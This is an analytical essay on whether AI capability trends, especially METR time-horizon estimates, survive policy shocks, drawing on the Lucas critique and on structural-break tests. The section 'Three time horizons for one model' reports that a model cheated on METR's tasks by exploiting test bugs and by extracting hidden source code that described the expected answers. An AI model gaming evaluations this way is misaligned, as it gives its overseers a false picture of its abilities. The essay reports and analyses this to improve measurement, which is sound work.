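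Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. They recommend private test sets and benchmarks with new questions every month. These would reduce contamination, but a forecaster would still have to join several benchmarks to draw a long trend. Benchmark designers usually make each new test hard for current models, so the combined trend depends partly on how much harder they decide to make each test.

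### Three time horizons for one model

METR (2026) found a different measurement problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

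The estimated time horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts. The last column of the table shows when later models would reach a work-month (167 hours) if the horizon doubled every four months from that starting point.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Work-month reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | October 2027 |
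| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | November 2026 |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Already reached |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that METR's standard method puts GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and behind Claude Mythos. If cheating counts as success, the same test results show an enormous improvement.

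Counting every cheating attempt as a failure could understate a model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting them all as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

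METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It relied partly on other benchmark results from OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That is a reasonable way to judge one model, but a conclusion that relies partly on the trend can't also be evidence that the trend has continued.

### What competition keeps steady

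Competition limits how far any one company can depart from the trend. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that models that can run on a personal computer trail the frontier by less than a year. A developer that stopped improving its models would therefore soon struggle to charge more than its rivals.

If the leading developer pauses while the others continue as before, the frontier falls behind its old path by the length of the pause or of the developer's lead, whichever is shorter. For example, if a company three months ahead paused for a year, it would fall a year behind its own trend, but the frontier would fall only three months behind. The delay could be longer if rivals had been relying on the leader's models to train their own.

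Competition makes the industry's capability trend steadier than any one company's, but it doesn't steady the trends in training compute and benchmark scores in the same way. In 2024 and 2025 it pushed developers toward the same cheaper training methods, so the compute used to train the best models departed from its trend across much of the industry at once. Competition also gives every developer a reason to do well on the same popular benchmarks.

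A mandatory slowdown would remove much of the steadying effect of competition, because all the companies it covered would slow down together. If the United States made its developers pause for a year, no American rival could take over from the leader. Chinese developers could if they kept their present pace, but the frontier would not advance during the six to 12 months they needed to catch up.

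## The case that trends survive regime changes

Export controls, new laws, falling share prices and developers' own pauses could all break an AI trend in the way Lucas described. But economists have looked for such breaks in their own data for decades, and many came to doubt that the effect matters much. In *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, Lubik and Surico (2006) think it does matter, and write that the critique "comes as close to a natural law as seems possible in macroeconomics." Yet they find its lack of empirical support surprising. If people's responses to new policies rarely change an economic relationship enough to detect, forecasters have less reason to worry that such responses will break AI trends.

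### A test on British money

Economists often test the critique by looking for super exogeneity. A variable is super exogenous to an equation if the equation's parameters stay the same when the process that generates the variable changes. Farmer (2002), in *Why Does Data Reject the Lucas Critique?*, explains the idea with a small model of prices and money. Without its random shocks, the model is

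$$p_t = \alpha E_t p_{t+1} + \beta m_t, \qquad m_t = \mu m_{t-1}.$$

Here $p_t$ is the price level and $m_t$ the money supply, both in logarithms. Prices depend on the money supply and on the price people expect next period, $E_t p_{t+1}$. The central bank's policy is $\mu$, the share of any change in the money supply that lasts into the next period. If people know $\mu$ and $\alpha\mu$ is less than 1, prices follow

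$$p_t = \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha\mu}\,m_t.$$

Suppose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5. A 1% rise in the money supply then raises prices by 0.56% if $\mu$ is 0.2. If $\mu$ is 0.9, it raises them by 0.91%, because people expect more of the extra money to last. An economist who fits prices to money should therefore find a new coefficient after $\mu$ changes. If the policy equation breaks but the price equation doesn't, the critique doesn't apply.

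Carlo Favero and David Hendry looked for this pattern in British data in 1992. According to Farmer, they found a break in the process behind the money supply, but a single equation for money demand (the amount of money people want to hold) fitted the whole period. That equation included expected inflation, so it should have shifted if people had revised their expectations as the theory predicts. Favero and Hendry concluded that people's expectations were not rational in Lucas's sense.

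Farmer accepts their finding for the sake of argument but not their conclusion. In some models, several paths of prices can each come true if people expect them, and the price equation then doesn't contain $\mu$. So the equation could survive the change of policy even if people had rational expectations.

The British result was not unusual. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no empirical evidence for the critique. *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), a statistical review of the published tests, reports that support for the critique disappears once one discounts models with questionable specifications.

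### Could the tests have missed it?

A test may find no break simply because it is too weak to detect one. In *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, Lindé (2001) applied the super exogeneity test to a model economy built so that the critique matters. The test could not detect the effect in small samples.

Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, considered Lindé's model economy unrealistic and ran the experiment with estimates of how American monetary policy had changed. By one estimate, the Federal Reserve raised interest rates by about 0.8 points for each point of inflation in the 1960s and 1970s, and by about 1.5 points between 1987 and 1997. Rudebusch scaled both figures up because the first would have made his model economy unstable. He simulated 30 years under an old rule and 30 under a new one, 5,000 times for each combination of rules and model. The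 people in the simulations looked ahead and recognized the new rule at once.

Rudebusch then fitted equations that ignored expectations, the kind Lucas had warned against, and applied the Chow test. It compares a single equation for the whole period with separate equations for each half, and gives a false positive 5% of the time when nothing has changed. In his simulations the relationships had changed, yet the median detection rate was only 6%, and the highest was 15.8%.

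Those figures alone could mean the test is weak. However, the fitted equations also gave similar forecasts of how the economy would respond to a shock, whichever rule had produced the data. The main exception was an economy more sensitive to interest rates, where a new rule changed the equations more. So Rudebusch's result supports the limited claim that moderate policy changes do little harm to a forecasting equation when people don't react very strongly.

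Lubik and Surico argue that the Chow test can miss a break because it assumes that an equation's random errors are the same size before and after it, when a new policy can change their size too. In their simulations, a tougher policy on inflation cut the typical error in the inflation equation by more than half. Correcting for this raised the chance of detecting the break in that equation from 9% to 45%, and to 78% with about twice as much data. On American data from 1960 to 2005, the standard test found no clear break in the equations for output or inflation. The corrected test found breaks in both, and in the equation for interest rates, all between 1980 and 1983, soon after the Federal Reserve became much tougher on inflation.

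Lubik and Surico also simulated a more drastic policy change than Rudebusch did. It began with a policy so weak that people's expectations could drive inflation by themselves. When they simulated a switch between two policies that both prevented this, the corrected test found the break in the inflation equation only 23% of the time. Together, the two studies suggest that the effect is real but often small for moderate policy changes, and that it grows with the size of the change.

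Rudebusch's test missed most breaks even with 60 years of quarterly figures, and METR's chart covers only seven years. If a forecaster tests that chart for the effects of a new policy and finds none, that is very weak evidence that the policy had no effect.

### Policies too modest to change beliefs

In *Modest policy interventions*, Leeper and Zha (2003) offer a way to judge beforehand whether the critique is likely to matter. In their model, the government switches between two regimes at random, and people can only infer the current one from its actions. A policy action has a direct effect, which an ordinary forecasting equation captures. If the action also convinces people that the regime has changed, it has an additional effect through their expectations, and the equation misses that effect.

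To tell them apart, Leeper and Zha compare an action's direct effect over the next $K$ periods with the usual variation in such effects:

$$Z = \frac{\sum_{s=0}^{K-1} C_s\,\varepsilon_{T+K-s}}{\sqrt{\sum_{s=0}^{K-1} C_s^2}}$$

Each $\varepsilon$ is a policy surprise, measured in standard deviations of past surprises, and $C_s$ is its effect after $s$ periods. An action is modest if $Z$ stays well below 2 in absolute value. People then have no reason to suspect a new regime, because governments often take such actions.

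Small actions can fail this test if they continue. Suppose every surprise has the same lasting effect, so all the $C_s$ are equal. Over 12 months, a single surprise of 1.5 standard deviations scores about 0.4, while a surprise of 0.8 standard deviations every month scores 2.8. Leeper and Zha found the same pattern in their model, where small, persistent changes were more likely to disrupt a forecasting equation than large, brief ones. Using American data, they judged as modest many of the actions that the Federal Reserve routinely considers, even though those actions could noticeably change the economic outlook.

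By this reasoning, an 11-day training pause at OpenAI is unlikely to make investors and rivals rethink their plans. A waiting period before every new generation of models might, even if each wait were short. But nobody can calculate $Z$ for AI policy yet, because that requires a record of normal surprises and most of the policies are new. Even for monetary policy, economists don't know much about how far policymakers can depart from a rule before people stop believing in it, as Leeper said in Haltom's interview *Eric Leeper* (2015).

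### Hendry's explanation of forecast failure

Hendry, who had tested the critique on British monetary data, later argued that economists misunderstood why their forecasts fail. His paper *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique* breaks a forecast error into eight parts to find which of them can be large and consistently in the same direction.

Take a single series, $y$, that tends to return to a long-run mean, $\varphi$. A fraction $\rho$ of any gap from the mean lasts into the next period. A forecaster knows both numbers and makes a forecast at time $T$. Then they change to $\varphi^*$ and $\rho^*$. Her error $h$ periods later begins with these two terms:

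$$\big(1-(\rho^*)^h\big)(\varphi^*-\varphi) \;+\; \big((\rho^*)^h-\rho^h\big)(y_T-\varphi) \;+\;\cdots$$

The leading term in the forecast error is the shift in the long-run mean, multiplied by the share of the shift that has reached the series after $h$ periods. It always has the same sign as the shift and grows with the forecast horizon. A second term comes from a change in how the series reacts, and it averages to zero because $y_T$ is as likely to be above its old mean as below it. The remaining terms, including estimation errors and random shocks, also mostly average out in a well-built model.

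Suppose $y$ is the number of times that METR's time horizon doubles in a year, and its mean rises from 1.7 (a doubling time of seven months) to 3 (four months). If $\rho^*$ is 0.5 and growth starts at its old mean, the forecast is too low by 0.6 doublings in the first year, 1.0 in the second and 1.1 in the third. By the end of the third year, the true horizon is more than six times the forecast. If $\rho$ had changed but the mean had not, the forecast would have been correct on average.

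Lucas was concerned with changes in how people react. According to Hendry, such changes cause little systematic forecast failure unless they also shift a long-run mean. This exception could apply to AI, because a new policy could lower its mean growth by changing how investors or developers respond.

Hendry also argues that a forecast that ignores causes can beat one based on the right causes. After the mean shifts, a causal model that still uses the old mean repeats the same error every year until someone corrects it. An analyst who expects next year's growth to equal this year's is wrong once and then right on average. Hendry cites a comparison at Norway's central bank in which a simple rule of this type won more often than any other method in forecasts of up to a year, but did worst over three years.

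He adds that if such rules work, sensible people will use them too. They will keep the same rule when policy changes, even though its forecasts will change. For example, if investors always expect last year's growth in AI to continue, the relation between past growth and chip orders could survive a new law. Lucas's argument requires investors to work out what the new law implies for the future, and Hendry thinks people can't do this when large, unexpected shifts keep happening.

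Extrapolating a trend is still risky. A straight line on a log chart consists of a starting point and a mean growth rate, so the shift that Hendry blames for most forecast failures also makes extrapolation fail. His argument also gives governments little reason to trust fitted equations when choosing policy. A change in people's reactions can be hard to see in the data while the fitted equation blends the old regime with the new, and such an equation can even get the direction of a policy's effect wrong.

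### Which AI trends held

Three past disturbances could have broken AI trends. Capability mostly kept rising through them, and the trends that did bend downward were usually trends in inputs.

| Disturbance | Capability | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls on China, from October 2022 | The lag of open models, now mostly Chinese, rose only from three months to four | Chinese growth slowed, but a year before the controls |
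| Move to reasoning models, from September 2024 | Time horizons doubled every four months instead of every seven | GPT-5 used about a fifteenth of what the old pattern implied |
| Developers' pauses, 2026 | No visible slowdown by November, but too early to judge | Unknown, because most leading developers don't publish it |

Predictions that AI capability would level off have fared badly so far. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) describes a preprint by University of Pennsylvania researchers which argued that METR's curve was about to flatten. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on the same day, which, according to the essay, effectively debunked the preprint. This is an advocate's account, and although the new models gave the preprint no support, they can't rule out that the curve will flatten later.

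The second row of the table supports extrapolation less than it appears to. A forecaster who trusted the seven-month doubling time in 2024 would have expected horizons to grow 11-fold in two years. At the four-month rate, they grew 64-fold. The old trend broke because mean growth shifted, as Hendry would have expected. People who say the trend survived usually mean that progress did not slow.

### How substitution keeps a total smooth

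A capability trend can continue while its inputs change because developers have several ways to improve a model. When one yields less, they put more effort into the others, as OpenAI did when it turned from pre-training to post-training.

To see how much this can help, suppose a developer splits its budget equally between two methods, and each contributes progress in proportion to the amount spent on it raised to the power 0.8, so returns diminish slowly. The table shows how much yearly progress falls after three shocks.

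| Shock | Budget split stays the same | Developer moves its spending |
|---|---|---|
| One method yields half as much | 25% | 12% |
| Both methods yield half as much | 50% | 50% |
| The budget halves | 43% | 43% |

In the first row, the developer's best response is to move almost the whole budget to the method that still works. This halves the slowdown to 12%, which would be very hard to see on METR's chart. Progress would slow even less if the developer had more methods to choose from. But moving the budget doesn't help when every method gets worse at once or when there is less money to spend.

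This is also a changed response in Lucas's sense, but it keeps the total on trend while breaking the component trends. The smooth total can help a forecaster predict how capable models will be next year, but it isn't a reliable guide to how many chips developers will buy or how large a training run a law should cover.

### The lesson from semiconductors

Some AI forecasters take the argument further and say that including investment as a variable in a model makes its forecasts worse. They argue that in 1990, a straight line fitted to the date would have predicted future computer chips better than a model based on the industry's spending. In a rough chart offered as support, which covers the years up to about 2010, progress follows the date much more closely than it follows each year's revenue and investment. Cumulative investment fits better than yearly investment, but slightly worse than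 the date.

Forecasters who include investment in their AI models object that if a complete halt to investment would break the trend, as everyone agrees, a moderate cut should bend it. The usual reply is that many influences speed up or slow down progress, and they roughly cancel out unless one is very large. For example, better chips help engineers design the next ones, but each improvement is harder to find. Some work also has to happen in sequence, which takes time whatever the budget.

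Forecasters who include investment in their models are probably right that a moderate cut in it has some effect, but the effect could be too small to see. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a 10% fall in the growth rate of compute lengthens a seven-month doubling time to 7.8 months. After two years, the horizon would be about 21% shorter than on the old trend. METR's confidence intervals are much wider than that, so its chart could still look straight even if the model with investment were correct.

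The history of chips also has another explanation. In many industries, cost falls by a steady percentage each time the total number of units produced doubles, a pattern known as Wright's law. If $N$ is cumulative production and cost is proportional to $N^{-b}$, and if production grows at a constant rate, so that $N = N_0e^{gt}$, then

$$\ln(\text{cost}) = \text{constant} - b\,g\,t.$$

Cost then falls in a straight line against the calendar, even though time has no direct effect on cost. The slope depends on $g$, the growth of production, and the line is straight only while $g$ is constant. The good fit up to 2010 therefore can't show that production and investment had no effect. It is even weaker evidence about time horizons, which depend on the scale of training as well as on accumulated experience.

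### Mild shocks and severe ones

A trend's survival through many small shocks is weak evidence that it will survive a large one. Suppose a trend breaks if a shock exceeds some unknown threshold, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. Before any shocks, there is a 60% chance that a shock of size 6 would break the trend. Once the trend has survived a shock of size 2, that chance falls to 50%. Surviving ten more shocks of size 2 would leave it at 50%, because the first shock already showed that the threshold is at least 2.

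The shocks to AI so far have been mild by this standard. The chip controls were aimed mainly at one country and were partly evaded, and the longest announced pause began as a six-week delay at one company. Nobody has yet seen a binding cap on training compute, a pause that covers every leading developer, or several years of falling investment.

Total spending on AI kept growing through all of the shocks, so developers could afford to try new methods when old ones disappointed. Much of the apparent resilience may have come from that money. In the substitution example, a developer whose budget grows by a third while one of its two methods loses half its yield ends up making slightly more progress than before, and an outside observer would conclude that the loss hadn't mattered.

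A fall in spending would be a much harder test of the argument. Even if the fall in share prices since October 2026 leads companies to cut their orders, METR's trend would not start to slow until late 2028, given the delays assumed earlier for a crash. If horizons kept doubling every four months well beyond that date while spending stayed low, calendar time would have proved a better predictor than investment.

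## Detecting a break and forecasting across it

A forecaster who suspects that an AI trend has broken can test for a break now instead of waiting until 2028. But econometricians designed the standard tests for long economic series, and METR's chart has few points.

### Known and unknown dates

The Chow test, which Rudebusch applied to simulated monetary data, is meant for cases where the analyst knows in advance when the break might have happened. She fits one line to all the data, then separate lines to the data before and after that date. Separate lines always fit at least as well as a single one, so she needs to know whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce:

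$$F = \frac{(S_{\text{all}} - S_{\text{before}} - S_{\text{after}})/k}{(S_{\text{before}} + S_{\text{after}})/(n-2k)}$$

Each $S$ is the sum of the squared gaps between the data and a fitted line, $n$ is the number of data points, and $k$ is the number of coefficients in each line, here two (a level and a slope). Suppose a chart has 14 models, the single line gives a sum of 6, and the separate lines give a total of 3. Then $F = (3/2)/(3/10) = 5$. If nothing had changed, $F$ would exceed 4.1 only 5% of the time, so the break is statistically significant at the 5% level.

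That threshold applies only if she chose the date without looking at the data, for example because a law took effect that day. If she instead picks the date where the chart seems to bend, she has in effect tested every date and reported the best one. In a long series with no break at all, the most promising date passes the ordinary 5% test roughly a third of the time.

In 1993 the econometrician Donald Andrews published thresholds that allow for this search. The analyst calculates $F$ at every date except those near the ends of the series, then compares the largest value with Andrews's threshold. For two coefficients and a search over the middle 70% of a long series, the threshold rises from 3.0 to about 5.9, so an $F$ of 5 is no longer enough.

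Short series and series with a time trend need their own thresholds, and METR's chart shows a short series with a time trend. METR re-estimated only 14 models in January 2026. If the search for a break excludes the first and last 15% of them, the shortest segment has two models, and a line fits any two points exactly.

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method to several breaks in 1998. Their procedure compares every way of dividing a series into a given number of segments and keeps the one with the smallest total squared error. It adds another break only if the fit improves by more than a search would produce by chance, and it gives a confidence interval for each break date.

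Epoch AI takes a related approach to AI trends. One of the curves it considers is either a single line or a line with one bend, whichever has the lower Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

$$\text{BIC} = n\ln(S/n) + p\ln n$$

Here $p$ is the number of estimated values, so the second term penalizes complicated curves. In the 14-model example, halving $S$ lowers the first term by 9.7, while the three extra values (a new level, a new slope and the date) raise the second by 7.9. The BIC is therefore lower with the break, even though the break fails Andrews's test. With so few points, the result can depend on the method.

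Epoch AI also considers curves that speed up gradually, because a method that looks for a single bend will find one even in a smooth curve. Suppose an index's growth rises steadily from 5 points a year to 15 over four years. The best-fitting line with one bend shows growth jumping from 7.5 to 12.5 points a year at the halfway mark, even though there was no sudden change then.

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. This is good evidence that growth sped up, but much weaker evidence that it did so in April. The first reasoning model, an obvious possible cause, came out that September.

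### A large break that the tests missed

In *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, Hendry used a simulation to show how much a system can change without a test detecting it. The simulation had two quantities, each of which depended on the previous values of both. Halfway through 120 observations, three of the four coefficients reversed sign, while the average of each quantity stayed at zero. Before the break, for example, a rise of 1 in one quantity lowered the other by 0.2 in the next period, and after the break the same rise increased it by 0.2.

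In 1,000 runs of Hendry's simulation, Chow-type tests at the 5% level detected the break less than 25% of the time, even with the thresholds for a known break date, which give the tests their best chance. A model fitted to all 120 observations mixed the old and new behavior, and its predicted responses sometimes matched one regime and sometimes the other. By contrast, tests easily detect even small shifts in a series' average, because such shifts push all later observations in the same direction.

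In AI, suppose chip shortages used to slow algorithmic progress because researchers could run fewer experiments, but later began to speed it up because researchers concentrated on efficiency. This change would be very hard to detect as long as the average growth of compute and algorithms stayed the same. Missing it would barely affect a forecast that extrapolated the trend, but an official who used the old data to predict how new chip controls would affect algorithmic progress could get the direction wrong.

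A slowdown in average growth would be easier to detect, but it would still take time. Suppose the doubling time of METR's horizons lengthened from four months to eight. The old trend line would overestimate horizons by one more doubling every eight months. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 extended to 66 hours, about 2.5 doublings above the central estimate of 12 hours. With errors that large, the old line would stay inside a typical new model's interval for about 20 months. Measuring several models during that period would make the slowdown detectable sooner.

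### Which years to fit

The simplest way to allow for a break is to drop the older data. In January 2026, METR gave doubling times for three starting dates, on both its old collection of tasks and its new one. The last column of the table uses the doubling times from the new tasks to show how long it would take for horizons to grow from 16 hours to a work-month of 167 hours.

| Data used | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | From 16 to 167 hours |
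|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 22 months |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 15 months |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10 months |

METR rounds the 196-day figure to seven months. It barely changes between the two collections, partly because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023.

Whether growth since 2023 is clearly faster than the long-run rate depends on which tasks METR uses to measure it. The confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 129 to 211 days on the old tasks, which includes the long-run estimate of 196 days, and 107 to 161 days on the new ones, which excludes it. The new tasks lowered the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the fitted trend steeper. METR thinks the new set probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty. Some of the apparent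 acceleration therefore comes from the change of tasks.

The starting date matters just as much, because growth looks faster when the line starts at the end of a flat stretch. On the new tasks, the versions of GPT-4 from March and November 2023 have almost the same horizon, 3.5 and 3.6 minutes. A line from the March version to GPT-5's 214 minutes gives a doubling time of 148 days, while a line from the November version gives 109 days.

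Still, the case for a real break around 2024 doesn't rely only on hindsight. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), raised the possibility in March 2025. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the researchers had only six data points for the break, which suggested a doubling time of three to five months.

Later models give better evidence of a break than a date picked from the finished chart. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, had a horizon of about an hour. A year later, the best horizon should have been about 3.6 hours at the long-run rate, or between 5 and 16 hours at the faster one. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, and even the bottom of its interval, 5 hours, is above the long-run forecast. The result isn't conclusive, because the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet could have been as long as 106 minutes. That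 would raise the long-run forecast to 6.4 hours, which is within the interval for Opus 4.6.

The slope is also more robust than the individual points. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, including failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently too long or too short. At a four-month doubling time, that would move the projected date of a one-work-month horizon by about five months. An error that affected all the tasks equally would shift the whole line without changing its slope. The slope could change if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, which has not been tested.

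The choice of window matters even for a forecast of less than a year. When Cotra made her forecast in January 2026, the long-run rate implied a horizon of about 18 hours by December, while the rate since 2024 on the old tasks implied about 50 hours. She saw only a 20% chance of a horizon above about 40 hours, so she gave the faster trend less than a 20% chance of continuing until December, although it had already lasted almost two years.

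### A jump or a steeper line?

A series can jump once and then grow at its old rate, or it can start growing faster. The two are easy to confuse soon after the break but lead to very different forecasts. By Anthropic's figures, Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend line through the company's earlier models, equal to about five months of progress at the old rate of 13.6 points a year. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later, was about one point above the line.

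*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the jump may have been temporary. Mythos belongs to a new tier of larger models. If Anthropic trained it with more compute than the trend implied, progress could slow again as compute returned to trend. A single jump of 5.8 points raises the forecast for every later year by that amount. If growth instead became 1.9 times as fast, as METR estimated, the forecast would rise by about 12 more points every year.

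In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and no change in the growth rate. He thinks the unreleased models rule out this reading. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7 times to 1.9 times.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two reasons for caution. METR's overall estimate of the speedup in progress is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the break is a return to normal.

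### A plateau forecast, tested

Fitting an S-curve to a trend implies a forecast that the trend will break, since an S-curve eventually flattens. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted one to METR's estimates for 15 record-setting models. They estimated that its inflection point, where the curve begins to level off, was June 6, 2025.

A sigmoid is halfway to its ceiling at that point. The best models then had horizons of about 100 minutes on METR's old tasks, so the curve implied a ceiling of about three and a half hours. METR (2026) had already estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which the fit did not include. The interval for that estimate extended below the ceiling, to 1 hour 49 minutes, but the whole interval for Opus 4.6 was above it.

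The curve had nevertheless fitted the old data very well. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, while METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. In minutes, missing a 170-minute horizon by 10% adds 289 to the squared error, while missing a five-minute horizon by half adds only about 6. A curve can therefore score well by fitting the last few models closely, even if it fits most of the earlier ones poorly. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and describe their work as a plausible alternative to METR's forecast, not a refutation.

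Their more interesting model separates the abilities of the underlying language model from the gains due to reasoning:

$$h(d) = \gamma_1\,B(d)\,\big[1+\gamma_2\,R(d)\big]$$

Here $h$ is the horizon of a model released on date $d$, $B$ is its basic ability, $R$ is the quality of its reasoning, and the $\gamma$s are constants. $B$ and $R$ are both sigmoids. Because they are multiplied, a rapid rise in $R$ can keep their product growing after $B$ has leveled off. Ge and colleagues dated the inflection of $B$ to November 2024 and predicted that $R$ would reach its inflection in June 2026. They expected progress to level off after that unless there was another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning.

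This forecast is harder to judge because it stays close to METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026, so only results from later models can distinguish the two. Newsroom America reported that METR's November update still showed some capabilities improving exponentially, which counts against an early plateau, but four and a half months is a short test. Progress could level off first on work that needs judgment, where the update found models weaker and where developers find it harder to apply reinforcement learning because computers can't check the answers.

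Data from before the bend are little help in locating a ceiling, because a sigmoid grows almost exponentially at first, whatever its ceiling. Its percentage growth rate then falls gradually, reaching half its original value at the inflection point, so a log chart should show the slowdown before that point. METR's chart instead showed horizons growing faster over the months when the simple sigmoid was supposed to be flattening.

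### Starting again from recent data

Once growth has changed, a forecaster can recover by relying less on the past. The simple rule Hendry defended, that next year's growth will equal this year's, is a form of differencing. Suppose growth is a mean plus a random shock with variance $\sigma^2$, and the mean shifted by $s$ just before the latest observation. The expected squared errors are

$$\text{old mean: } \sigma^2 + s^2, \qquad \text{latest growth: } 2\sigma^2.$$

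The latest growth rate includes the shift, but it also includes this year's shock, which won't repeat. Differencing is therefore more accurate only if the shift is larger than a typical shock.

Another method, intercept correction, keeps the old model but adds its most recent error to the forecast. On a trend chart, this means moving the line up or down until it passes through the latest point. It works well after a jump but leaves the slope unchanged.

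The table compares these methods for a three-year forecast based on five yearly measurements of time horizons. Each measurement has a typical error of half a doubling, about the same as METR's error for Opus 4.5 on the new tasks. Growth was 1.7 doublings a year at first, and before the forecast it either stayed at that rate or rose to 3 doublings a year.

| Method | Typical error if growth stayed the same | Typical error if growth rose |
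|---|---|---|
| Fit a line to all five measurements | 1.8-fold | 13-fold |
| Move that line to the latest measurement | 1.8-fold | 9-fold |
| Extend a line through the last two measurements | 5.7-fold | 5.7-fold |

The line through two measurements is the safest choice after a break, but it works poorly when there has been no break, because it treats measurement error as a change in growth and extends it for three years. The long fit is less sensitive to such errors but slower to reflect a real change in growth. A forecaster who doesn't know whether growth has changed might reasonably use an intermediate window, such as the last two or three years of data.

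AI forecasters do this informally. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shortened its estimate of the current doubling time. Daniel Kokotajlo's median fell from 5.5 months to 4, and his colleague Eli Lifland's fell to 4.5. They gave METR's new tasks and several new models as reasons.

Kokotajlo also brought forward his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines an automated coder as AI good enough that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Only part of the change came from the new data. He also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon such a system would need from three years to one, which brings the date forward by about six months if time horizons double every four months.

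Re-anchoring also depends on which series the forecaster trusts. Naam points out that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's agents could complete at 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. A forecaster who re-anchored on those figures would lengthen a forecast that METR's data had just shortened. OpenAI's data have the advantage of describing actual work, but four months is a very short period for estimating a growth rate.

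### Using a cause to adjust the line

Structural models, such as the one that predicts time horizons from compute, can predict a break before it shows up in recent data. But they usually forecast badly if their constants have shifted. Hendry suggests combining the two kinds of model by taking the forecast from recent data and using the structural model only to estimate what a new policy would change.

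Suppose horizons are doubling every four months and a new law is expected to halve the growth of compute. Whitfill and colleagues' equation, fitted to 2018–2025, would give a doubling time of about 14 months, because it starts from the old doubling time of seven months. A forecaster who applies only the equation's proportional effect to the current four months gets eight. This estimate assumes that compute still matters as much as it did before the speedup, which is uncertain if much of the speedup came from AI doing research.

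Past breaks can also help forecasters predict the effects of later ones. Hendry describes a British model of consumer spending to which economists had added terms for changes in purchase tax, to repair failed forecasts. Those terms later predicted the effects of introducing value-added tax and of doubling it in 1979. AI developers' pauses in 2026 provide a little evidence of this kind. Their effects might help predict those of another short pause, but an 11-day stoppage is almost no guide to how researchers, investors and rivals would behave during a year-long one.

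Structural reasoning is especially useful when AI itself changes the growth rate. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback into three links: more capable models supply more research labor, that labor increases total research effort, and the effort improves the models. He takes METR's Anthropic findings as strong evidence for the first link, since a modest rise in capability brought a large rise in useful labor. They are weaker evidence for the second because, although progress roughly doubled in speed without hitting a compute limit, it could still hit one later, particularly if the best new algorithms work only at larger scale. A trend line would extend the faster growth without showing which link might fail.

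### Forecasts with a stated condition

A forecaster who can't predict policy can still say what would happen under each policy, as Sarma and colleagues recommend. They point out that an official learns little from a forecast that some event has a 20% chance unless it also includes how her decisions would change that chance.

The AI Futures Project's dates are conditional in this sense, because they assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi's review of the project's November 2026 update and other forecasts, notes that timelines would lengthen if developers or governments acted together to slow progress. Anyone who reads such a date as an unconditional prediction is therefore assuming that they won't.

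Conditions make a forecast easier to use but harder to grade. If a law delays the automated coder until 2030, Kokotajlo's median of mid-2028 isn't necessarily wrong, since its condition no longer holds. But a forecaster could excuse almost any miss this way, because some developer is always delaying something. So the forecaster should say beforehand what would break the condition, such as a pause of more than three months at two leading companies.

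Sarma and colleagues also want governments to decide in advance which developments should make them reconsider a forecast. They suggest reassessing longer timelines if AI systems independently complete several-week software projects, or if AI automates more than half of AI research. A work-month horizon would come close to meeting the first condition, although succeeding half the time on well-defined tasks is less demanding than running a real project. They think annual reviews would be too slow if progress is fast, and recommend tracking several indicators in real time. More frequent checks catch a break sooner, but they also increase the chance of mistaking random noise for a break.

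### A mix of regimes

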